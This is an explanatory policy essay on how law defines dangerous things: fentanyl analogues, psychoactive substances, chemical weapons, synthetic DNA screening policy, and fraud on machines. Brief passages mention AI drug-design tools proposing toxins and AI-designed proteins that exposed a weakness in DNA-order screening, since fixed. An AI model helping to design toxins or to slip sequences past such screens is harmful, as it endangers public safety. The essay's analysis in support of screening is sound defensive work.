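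The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that the class is both too broad, because it may include substances that have no effect, and too narrow, because it leaves out opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Both errors are to be expected when a law uses chemical structure as a proxy for effect. A bill introduced in 2019 would have fixed the second problem by covering every substance that activates the body's main opioid receptor, but it would have required testing what each substance does.

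The breadth of the class matters more because of the penalties. Federal law sets a minimum of five years in prison for distributing 10 grams of a mixture containing a fentanyl analogue, while the threshold for fentanyl itself is 40 grams. The 2025 Act applies these minimums to the whole class, so a court could have to impose one for a substance that has no effect on people. Other bills would have created a fast way to remove harmless substances from the class, but Congress left that out, although it would have burdened law enforcement very little.

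Congress made research easier. A scientist with federal health funding, or with permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test a drug on people, can now notify the DEA instead of submitting a full application. A scientist already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs can start within 30 days. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to decide. A registered researcher whose material is newly added to Schedule I can keep working while applying for permission.

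The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encountered far fewer new fentanyl relatives after the 2018 order. But China, a major source, imposed its own class-wide ban in 2019, so it is unclear how much of the drop the American order caused. Synthetic opioids from unrelated families have also spread since then.

At the UN, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs took a more cautious step towards controlling chemicals by family in 2024. It placed two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs under international control (INCB, 2025). An INCB presentation shows the 16 as two groups of close relatives, one of nine and one of seven, with no known legitimate use. The Commission named every member of each group, so traders can still look a chemical up, but relatives outside the groups remain unlisted. Listing whole groups also stretches the treaty's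 test of frequent illicit use, since illicit makers were probably not using all 16 frequently. That seems reasonable for chemicals with no lawful market, because it controls likely substitutes before makers switch to them.

### Anything that affects the mind

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the drugs it bans by their effect rather than their chemistry. It bans producing, selling or supplying for human consumption any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Supplying a banned substance carries up to seven years in prison, but possessing one for personal use is an offence only in places such as prisons.

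A new molecule is covered as soon as it exists. A supplier is guilty if he knew or suspected, or ought to have known or suspected, that the substance was psychoactive, and was at least reckless about whether someone would take it for that effect. A supplier who ought to have known or suspected therefore cannot rely on his ignorance, as he could under *McFadden*.

The government's drug advisers warned in 2015 that proof would be difficult, since the only conclusive way to show that a substance affects the mind is to give it to people. In practice, experts testify about how the substance acts on cells in a laboratory and what is known of its effects. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) lists challenges in which defendants argued that laughing gas was a medicine and therefore exempt, that it was not psychoactive, and that synthetic cannabinoids were not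 psychoactive. All three arguments failed. The Court of Appeal made the two rulings on laughing gas, so those rulings bind lower courts.

The definition has still caused confusion in borderline cases. In 2016 ministers accepted advice that poppers, a party drug, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later the Court of Appeal held in a laughing-gas case that an indirect effect is enough.

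Police forces identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs. Police recorded 492 arrests by the end of 2016, and the review reported around 270 prosecutions. Use fell considerably among adults, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 were taking them. But street dealers replaced shops, and use stayed high or rose in prisons. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

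Ministers had also promised to end the "cat and mouse" game in which makers replaced each banned drug with a slightly different one, but new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that makers still had reason to avoid the laws of other countries and the 1971 Act, which carries heavier penalties. The drug-reform group Transform concluded in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the law had failed to meet many of its goals, while the Home Office concluded that most of the main aims appeared to have been achieved. The Home Office has the stronger case on shops and general use, although the ban covers the whole country, which leaves no comparison group to test the claim against. Transform is right about substitution. The Act made new drugs illegal but did not reduce the incentive to invent them, and the government still adds the worst of them to the 1971 lists.

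### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the widest possible category. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or cause them permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon, and so is every precursor of one, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

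- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful work
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check whether the chemicals at a site fit their stated purpose. Hardly anyone admits to a hostile purpose, but research on antidotes does not require a tonne of nerve agent. Because the convention also depends on purpose, the same substance can be lawful in one setting and forbidden in another. Police may use tear gas against a riot, for example, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, has confirmed a riot control agent in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

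The convention applies however a chemical was made, as the OPCW had to make clear this year. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been killed with a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog. Chemists can also make the toxin in a laboratory, and researchers once studied it as a painkiller. It is not on any of the convention's lists. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that the convention covers the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, "regardless of its origin or method of production". Under a rule based on how the chemical was made, investigators would have had to establish whether the toxin came from a frog or a laboratory.

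The convention's lists serve mainly to organise inspection. Three schedules name the chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. An unlisted chemical is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it, but inspectors are much less likely to find it.

Member states changed the schedules for the first time in November 2019. In March 2018 attackers had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison. The attack breached the convention even though no schedule included Novichoks. The 2019 change added four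 entries to Schedule 1, most of them covering whole families, and took effect in June 2020.

A Russian chemist had revealed the existence of the Novichok programme in 1992, so the schedules were well over twenty years behind. Governments seem to have delayed listing the agents partly because doing so would have meant publishing what they were. Listing a drug does not usually raise this problem, because the drug is already on the market.

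### *Bond v. United States*

Congress copied the convention's definition into federal criminal law in 1998. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. She stole one toxic chemical from her employer and bought another online, then spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and front doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

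In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, even though the case seemed to fit the statute's words: the chemicals were toxic, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned that states normally deal with local assaults, and that courts should not read a federal law as taking over that job unless Congress has clearly said so. Nobody would ordinarily call what Bond did chemical warfare. Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning neglected goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

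Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but he thought the statute plainly covered her and would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her. He had the better reading of the text. The majority reached a sensible result by adding a limit that Congress had not written, and it left prosecutors to work out which crimes count as local. Most earlier prosecutions under the statute had involved terrorist plots or enough poison to kill many people, and prosecutors can still bring such cases.

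The definition's reference to quantities limits what counts as a permitted purpose, but it sets no minimum amount when the purpose is hostile. That makes sense in a treaty between governments, which are unlikely to have a dispute over something as small as a poisoned doorknob. In a criminal code, it turns almost every poisoning into a weapons offence. Legislators who borrow the treaty's approach could avoid this problem by requiring a risk of serious harm.

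### What the OPCW has concluded about AI

Researchers have shown that drug-design software can propose toxic chemicals as well as medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers these chemicals, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes new poisons as well as old ones. The convention also forbids developing chemical weapons, which probably covers someone who uses software to design one for an attack, though a design is not yet a chemical. AI does weaken the convention's schedules, and therefore the routine inspections that depend on them.

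The OPCW has been studying the subject for several years. In June 2025 it held a meeting with China in Shanghai, where delegates from 28 countries discussed the misuse of drug-discovery tools by terrorists and other non-state groups. *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records their view that easier access to new technology has lowered the threshold for misusing chemicals, and their call for AI guidelines consistent with the convention.

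A group of 15 experts set up under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board spent 2025 on a longer study. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter to the convention, and that future threats may not appear in the existing schedules. The experts think that AI tools and automated laboratories reduce the need for the hands-on experience that illicit work has traditionally required. They also expect signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use software and online services, and less in purchases of chemicals and equipment.

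The group made 16 recommendations. Several would help the OPCW use AI in its own work, for example to process countries' declarations, with people checking the results. Others concern misuse:

- The OPCW should keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying particular attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check.
- It should draw up warning signs of misuse with national authorities.
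- It should monitor automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely.
- It should use AI itself to look for dangerous chemicals and gaps in the schedules.

Toolmakers could verify who their customers are and block requests for prohibited chemicals, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. But according to the report, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can only encourage toolmakers to do this. National governments could require such checks.

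The proposal to search for gaps is the most promising, because it could let the OPCW add families to the schedules before anyone uses them. But a public schedule of newly found poisons would help people who want to use them as weapons, the same problem that delayed the listing of Novichoks. A broad family entry reveals less than a list of individual chemicals but covers more lawful chemistry. The report does not settle how member states should handle this problem. In March 2026, the advisory board still had to formally adopt the report, and the Director-General still had to endorse it.

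### Proof, fair warning and research

| Definition | What someone has to prove | Warning to a careful person | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Which chemical it is | Clear | Small, and limited to listed chemicals |
| "Substantially similar" | Similar structure and effect, plus the defendant's knowledge | Poor, since a jury decides afterwards | Small if nobody will consume the substance |
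| Chemical family | That the structure fits the criteria | Clear to a chemist, poor for anyone else | Largest, since it covers untested substances |
| Effect on the mind | That the substance is psychoactive | Fairly clear, except for unusual substances | Small, with an exemption for approved research |
| Purpose | What the holder intended, often from types and quantities | Clear, since people know their own purposes | Small, apart from declaring scheduled chemicals |

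A customs officer can have a drum of white powder tested to find out what it is, but the test won't show what the recipient plans to do with it. This is why the Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules as well as a purpose test, and why Britain keeps its drug lists alongside the 2016 Act. Lists and families help officials who have to act before any harm occurs. Definitions by effect and purpose work better in court, where there is time to hear experts and look at what the defendant wrote and bought.

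Whether the law gives fair warning depends on who has to follow it. A chemical company can check a structure against the fentanyl criteria in minutes, but a person carrying a packet for somebody else cannot, and faces the same minimum sentence if prosecutors prove the required knowledge. The *McFadden* rule matters most for people in that position, and would matter more if software produced a steady supply of new substances that even their sellers could not identify.

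Family bans hinder research most because they cover chemicals before anyone knows what they do. A relative of fentanyl might block opioids instead of acting like one, as the drugs that reverse overdoses do, but a scientist has to register with the DEA before testing it. The British Act exempts approved research, and the Home Office found no evidence that the ban had hindered it. The American rules of 2025 shorten the wait for registration, but only scientists with government health funding or permission for human trials can use the quickest route. A privately funded chemist at an earlier stage still has to apply in the ordinary way.

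## Synthetic DNA: from lists of organisms to what a sequence does

Governments first controlled dangerous germs much as they control drug precursors, by listing them by name. That worked while people could only get a germ from nature or from another laboratory. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, using its published genetic sequence. Since then, a list of names has been a weaker guide to what somebody could make. American policy has moved in steps from controlling organisms by name towards controlling DNA by what it does. On 5 November 2026 the White House made the screening of DNA orders a firm condition of federal research money. The policy does not apply in full until October 2027, and it does not cover anyone who works without that money.

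### What ordering DNA means

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, and their order carries instructions that a cell can follow. A gene is a stretch of the chain, usually one with the instructions for a protein. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA, and both are called nucleic acids.

Biologists who need a gene often order it by entering its sequence on a supplier's website. The supplier makes the DNA chemically and mails it to them. Most orders are for routine work on vaccines, diagnostic tests or industrial enzymes. Suppliers can now make much longer pieces than they once could, and scientists have joined such pieces into whole viral and bacterial genomes. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers to make DNA themselves.

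The supplier is a good place to control synthetic DNA because the order describes the product exactly, before it exists. Someone who buys an industrial solvent reveals little about its intended use, whereas someone who orders a gene has to give its sequence. The supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. Screening allows it to refuse particular sequences to buyers with no legitimate scientific use for them (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). It also catches designs that come from software, since a sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it.

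### The Select Agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. No federal law stopped a private person from owning them, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over how he obtained them. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring rules on transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to possession.

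These rules are built on the Select Agent list, which names several dozen viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins. Anyone who wants to hold one must register with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. The departments must review the list at least every two years. When HHS chooses agents that threaten people, it must consider how much harm each one does, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist.

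The rules also cover nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and some that carry the instructions for a listed toxin. These controls rely on a list, but one entry also depends on how the organism was made. In 2021 HHS added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but only those that result from "deliberate manipulation".

Like the chemical treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose, and it has no list of organisms. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" and any new organism made as a weapon, but a supplier cannot tell from the treaty which orders to refuse. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and Berman, 2026) discusses screening orders as a way to control the trade in synthetic DNA in practice.

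### Likeness to a listed agent

Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for gene suppliers to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026). Their paper, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describes American policy as a series of reactions by government and industry, starting with their response to the poliovirus experiment.

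The government joined in when HHS published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009. The final version, issued in October 2010, was voluntary. It asked suppliers to compare each order with GenBank, a public database of known sequences. If the closest match belonged to a listed agent, the supplier was to check the customer more closely before filling the order.

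This definition is based on resemblance, like the "substantially similar" test for drugs. It is much easier to apply, because a DNA sequence is a string of letters and a computer can count how many two sequences share. Congress had already used this kind of definition in 2004, when it made unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus a crime and defined the virus to include any derivative that shares more than a set percentage of its genes.

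Similarity is still only a proxy for danger. Listed bacteria share many harmless genes with ordinary bacteria, and some unlisted organisms carry harmful genes. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed proteins had exposed a weakness in similarity-based screening, and that screening software vendors had fixed most of it.

### Sequences of concern

New guidance in October 2023 made the definition depend partly on function. HHS (2023) applied the term "sequences of concern" first to sequences from regulated organisms and toxins. It said screening should expand to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improve. It also asked suppliers to have a way to recognise sequences "designed to circumvent lists of regulated organisms or toxins".

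The guidance also applied to more people. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, explains that makers of benchtop machines should identify sequences of concern before a machine produces them. Suppliers should verify everyone who will receive such a sequence, and all parties should keep records when it is transferred.

All of this was still advice. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) tied federal funding to screening, which it presented as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers declared their own compliance. The wider definition, covering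 harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, was due to apply from October 2026.

The purchasing condition was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, but it never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for leaving the framework's status uncertain instead of strengthening oversight.

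| Rule | What counts as dangerous | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent rules, from 1997 | Named organisms and toxins, and some nucleic acids that can produce them | Anyone in the United States |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | A sequence whose closest match belongs to a listed agent | Nobody |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | The same, growing to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity | Nobody |
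| White House framework, 2024 | The same, with the wider definition due in October 2026 | Federally funded buyers, relying on suppliers' own declarations |
| National policy, 2026 | Whatever is on a list, or caught by an algorithm, that a federal agency maintains | Federally funded buyers, relying on suppliers whose screening the government has checked |

### Why function is attractive and hard to define

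A definition by function should fit the harm better. It covers a new toxin as soon as somebody designs it, wherever the design came from, and it leaves out the harmless genes of a dangerous bacterium. Britain's ban on anything that affects the mind also defines its target by effect. But a DNA supplier has to judge the effect from a sequence alone while a customer waits for delivery, without the seized powder and the months to prepare expert evidence that a British prosecutor has.

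In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies considered whether the government could replace the Select Agent list with predictions made from sequences. Its report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, concluded that this was not feasible then or in the foreseeable future. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on interactions among many of its genes, and on the host and the surroundings. Several of the facts that put an agent on the list, such as whether a vaccine exists, are not in its genome.

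The committee proposed, more modestly, that sequences could help decide whether an organism belongs to a listed species, which would show laboratories more clearly what the list covers. For worrying sequences outside the list, it suggested a "yellow flag", a prompt for caution without the legal force of a listing.

Biologists can predict far more now than in 2010. Software can work out the folded shape of most proteins from their sequences, and AI models can design new proteins to do a chosen job. Predictions are more reliable for a single protein than for a whole organism, so function works better as a test for toxins, where one molecule may do all the damage, than for viruses, where the harm comes from many parts acting together inside a person.

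Two of the older difficulties remain even with better prediction. Proving that a new sequence is dangerous may mean making it, and a responsible laboratory should not do that merely to complete a database. The same function can also have good and bad uses. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known and a select agent, but it is also the active ingredient of Botox. A supplier that knows what a sequence does still has to ask who wants it and for what purpose.

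False alarms also cost money, because somebody has to review each one. Suppose one order in 100,000 deserves refusal and a screen wrongly flags one harmless order in 100. Out of a million orders, ten deserve refusal and about 10,000 are false alarms. A wider definition catches more of the ten but also raises more false alarms, and a supplier that pays for the reviews will notice the extra false alarms first.

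A loose definition is easier to tolerate in DNA screening than in criminal law, where a seller may go to prison if a jury decides that a drug is "substantially similar" to a banned one. A supplier that decides a sequence is of concern usually asks the customer questions, which the customer can answer. This is close to the committee's yellow flag, and it is the best reason to think that a definition by function can work for screening, even though the committee was right to reject it as a replacement for the list.

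### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The same executive order led to a second policy, which covers what scientists do in the laboratory rather than what they buy. According to the National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the policy bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for work in countries of concern, and sets up risk-based oversight for all other life sciences research.

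The 2025 order defined dangerous gain-of-function research by its outcome. The definition covers work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The work counts if it seeks or achieves one of several listed results, so the definition includes work that produces a more dangerous virus by accident.

The law firm Butler Snow's note *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* describes a move from a mainly list-based model to a broader, risk-based one. The 2024 policy applied largely to specified pathogens. The new policy, which replaces it, can cover research on any biological agent that could produce one of the designated outcomes.

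Scientists have complained about the wording, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear its vagueness will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund. Vagueness is a bigger problem here than it would be for screening, because a university has to judge an experiment's likely outcome before running it, and a wrong guess can cost it money.

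Purely computational work fits the definition badly, because a scientist who uses software to design a more harmful protein has done no research on an infectious agent, at least until somebody makes the protein. The 2024 policy only encouraged institutions to oversee such work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the new approach to AI as monitoring, a much lighter measure than a funding ban. Agencies had until late November to publish guidance on carrying out the policy, which is the natural place to specify how much computational work the policy covers. The check on DNA orders remains the firmer control for a design that exists only on a computer.

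### The national policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) replaces the 2024 framework. Once fully in force, it will also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. The most detailed account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that wants mandatory screening.

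Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from an "Adherent Supplier". HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep the public list of these suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has verified;
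- check who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards and maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern. It will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary. This testing is the biggest change from 2024, when a supplier only had to declare that it complied. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve.

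Benchtop machines are a harder case, because no supplier stands between the user and the DNA to screen orders. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. Now each machine must itself block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked.

Leaving the definition to NIST, instead of writing it into the policy, lets the agency add a sequence when biologists learn what it does, without the kind of vote that UN drug listings need. NIST could also keep some details private. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, lists "strategic ambiguity" as a goal for 2030, meaning that nobody with bad intentions should be able to work out which suppliers might let an order through. Secrecy of that kind would be unfair to defendants in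 criminal law. Here, though, the people at risk of a penalty need to know which suppliers are approved, not which sequences are listed, so the government can warn them fairly without publishing a list of dangerous genes.

The penalties fall mainly on grant recipients. A violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a federal fraud law that allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Under the Act, a falsehood must be "material", meaning important to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a rule a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but doesn't settle it. A university that knowingly bought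 from an unapproved supplier would be in serious trouble, while one that made an honest mistake probably would not be liable under the Act.

### Who is outside the policy

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so whether it applies to an order for the same sequence from the same supplier can depend on who funds the buyer's research. NTI quotes a line in the policy about encouraging its "applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds nothing in the text that would bring this about.

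This gap matters more than its size suggests, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to rely on a federal grant. The policy can stop that person only if suppliers screen every customer in order to keep their federally funded ones. Many may well do so, since running one process for all orders is simpler than running two. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little to gain from screening. The Johns Hopkins center made the same point about the voluntary system, in which firms that skipped screening saved money at the expense of those that did it.

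*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but said some of its key wording was unclear. He hopes suppliers will eventually screen everybody.

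Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected to the policy's limited scope. It applies only within the United States. It covers newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. It also concentrates on synthetic DNA, though scientists have many other ways to alter an organism. This last limit is the familiar weakness of a process-based rule, because screening happens only if someone makes the sequence in one particular way, however carefully NIST defines a dangerous sequence. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

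Another worry is whether NIST will have the money for its work. It has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers within about eleven months, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money was assured, and Esvelt expected a great deal of extra work for university biosafety officers. A delay at NIST would hold up everything else, because a supplier can't qualify without a verified screener.

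The policy is also less secure than a statute because it came from the executive branch. A later president could revise it as easily as the 2025 order undid the 2024 framework. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years.

### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can extend the duty to everyone who sells DNA in the United States. The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require all suppliers selling to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The bill's text, reproduced by Congress Docket, covers resellers and companies that make or sell benchtop machines, and gives the Secretary of Commerce a role.

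The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, also has supporters in both parties. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) still lists it with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to merge the bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. NTI's preferred version would also cover foreign customers, give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules, and have NIST test screeners against sequences designed with AI.

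A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, concerns only the standards. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2026 to 2030, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The money would come from sums Congress has already authorised for the agency, so the bill would reserve part of the agency's budget for this work without increasing the total.

Support for mandatory screening and record-keeping is unusually broad. An open letter published on 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called on lawmakers to require both. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Three weeks later Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote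 to the White House science office about the same risks, quoting the letter's warning that the "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode" because of AI (Ossoff 2026).

Some of these signatories also have commercial reasons to sign. DNA companies that already screen would like their cheaper competitors to bear the same cost, and AI companies may prefer a control that falls on DNA suppliers to one that falls on their models. These motives don't weaken the argument for checking a physical product at the point of sale. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief that favours enforceable rules, lists regulatory capture as a risk, meaning that an industry could shape the rules to suit itself. Established suppliers could, for instance, press for paperwork that new competitors cannot afford.

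### Britain and the European Union

Britain has relied on guidance. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, first published in October 2024, addresses laboratories as well as suppliers and aims to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse without obstructing legitimate research. It creates no offence or penalty, so a British supplier can ignore it without breaking any screening law. The American system had the same weakness before 2024.

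The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, a bill mostly about helping the industry grow. The biosecurity chapter would require suppliers to check customers and sequences before providing certain biotechnology products, and it also covers benchtop equipment. Unlike the American policy, it would apply regardless of who funds the research. It cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

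American purchasing rules may affect foreign suppliers sooner. Hopkins argues that companies abroad will adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. This partly answers Gronvall's objection that the policy does not apply outside the United States, because a German or Chinese company that wants orders from American universities will have to become an Adherent Supplier. The rules do not affect companies without American customers, so Hopkins counts the limits of American jurisdiction among the main difficulties.

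## Fraud when the one deceived is a machine

The American policy on DNA orders is a month old, so nobody knows yet how well it will work, but fraud law has a much longer record. In England, deception used to mean making a person believe something false, so someone who fed false information to a computer could escape conviction. West Germany added a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986, and the British Parliament rewrote its main fraud offence in 2006. Neither legislature was thinking of AI, but both laws probably cover most lies told to an AI agent to make it pay out money.

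### Why lying to a machine was not deception

An English judge said in 1903 that to deceive is "to induce a man to believe" something false. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, quotes him in its 1999 consultation paper, *Legislating the Criminal Code Fraud and Deception*. In 1968 Parliament replaced the offence of obtaining property by "false pretences" with one of obtaining it by "deception". The drafters wanted to shift the emphasis from the defendant's conduct to the victim's state of mind.

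*Criminal Law Conspiracy to Defraud*, the English commission's 1987 working paper, reports the Scottish Law Commission's later view that the old offence would have covered fraud on machines, because a pretence can be false without anyone believing it. If this view is right, Parliament created the problem when it modernised the wording, a year after Britain's first cash machine opened.

Lawyers usually cited *Davies v Flackett* (1973) for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine, because a machine has no mind. In that case, a motorist left an automatic car park without paying. In a 1999 paper, the Law Commission called the rule settled but found little direct authority for it. One of its few examples was a trial judge's ruling that jamming a parking meter with the ring from a beer can was not deception.

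The High Court returned to the point in *Re Holmes* (2004). Matthew Holmes was in Brixton Prison awaiting extradition to Germany on suspicion of a deception offence, and he argued that the evidence did not show an offence under English law. The summary in LCCSA's *Matthew Darren Holmes v (1) Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004) covers only a ruling on when a bank has "credited" an account. But *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article by a defence lawyer, cites the case for the rule that a machine, such as a railway ticket machine, cannot think and so cannot be deceived.

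The gap was narrower than it sounds. Someone who used a false coin to get chocolate from a vending machine was guilty of theft, just as if he had broken it open. But a service is not property, so using the same coin to run a washing machine in a launderette was neither theft nor deception, and a prosecutor might have had nothing to charge except dishonest use of the electricity. Two people who planned it together were guilty of conspiracy to defraud, which didn't require deception. Parliament had dealt with a few cases one at a time. For forgery and VAT, it provided that making a machine respond to a false document counted as making a person accept it.

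The requirement that a victim believe something false caused problems even when the victim was human. Shops accept a bank card because the bank has promised to pay, and rarely think about whether the customer has permission to use it. In two cases, decided in 1976 and 1981, the House of Lords upheld convictions by treating the person who accepted the card as deceived, although one shop manager insisted that she did not care about the state of the customer's account. Defence lawyers learned to ask such witnesses whether they had thought about the customer's permission at all.

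### The Law Commission changes its mind

In 1987 the Law Commission considered two solutions. Parliament could extend the definition of deception to cover making a machine respond to false statements as if they were true, or it could create an offence of dishonestly making a machine operate against its owner's wishes. The Commission preferred the first, because the second might criminalise a secretary who typed a personal letter on an office typewriter.

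It consulted banks, insurers and British Telecom in 1993 and found no system that justified a new offence. By 1999 it had changed its view because of the internet. A website could take a card number, check it against a list of stolen cards and sell a theatre seat with no person involved.

In its 2002 report, the Law Commission rejected the solution it had preferred in 1987, which was to extend the word "deception" to cover machines. It said this would be artificial and would cause new difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims. It also thought the wrong lay in taking something valuable without paying, not in giving false information. Suppose one person reads a subscription website with somebody else's password, while another finds a way around the password screen. Only the first has given the machine false information, but both have used the same service without paying.

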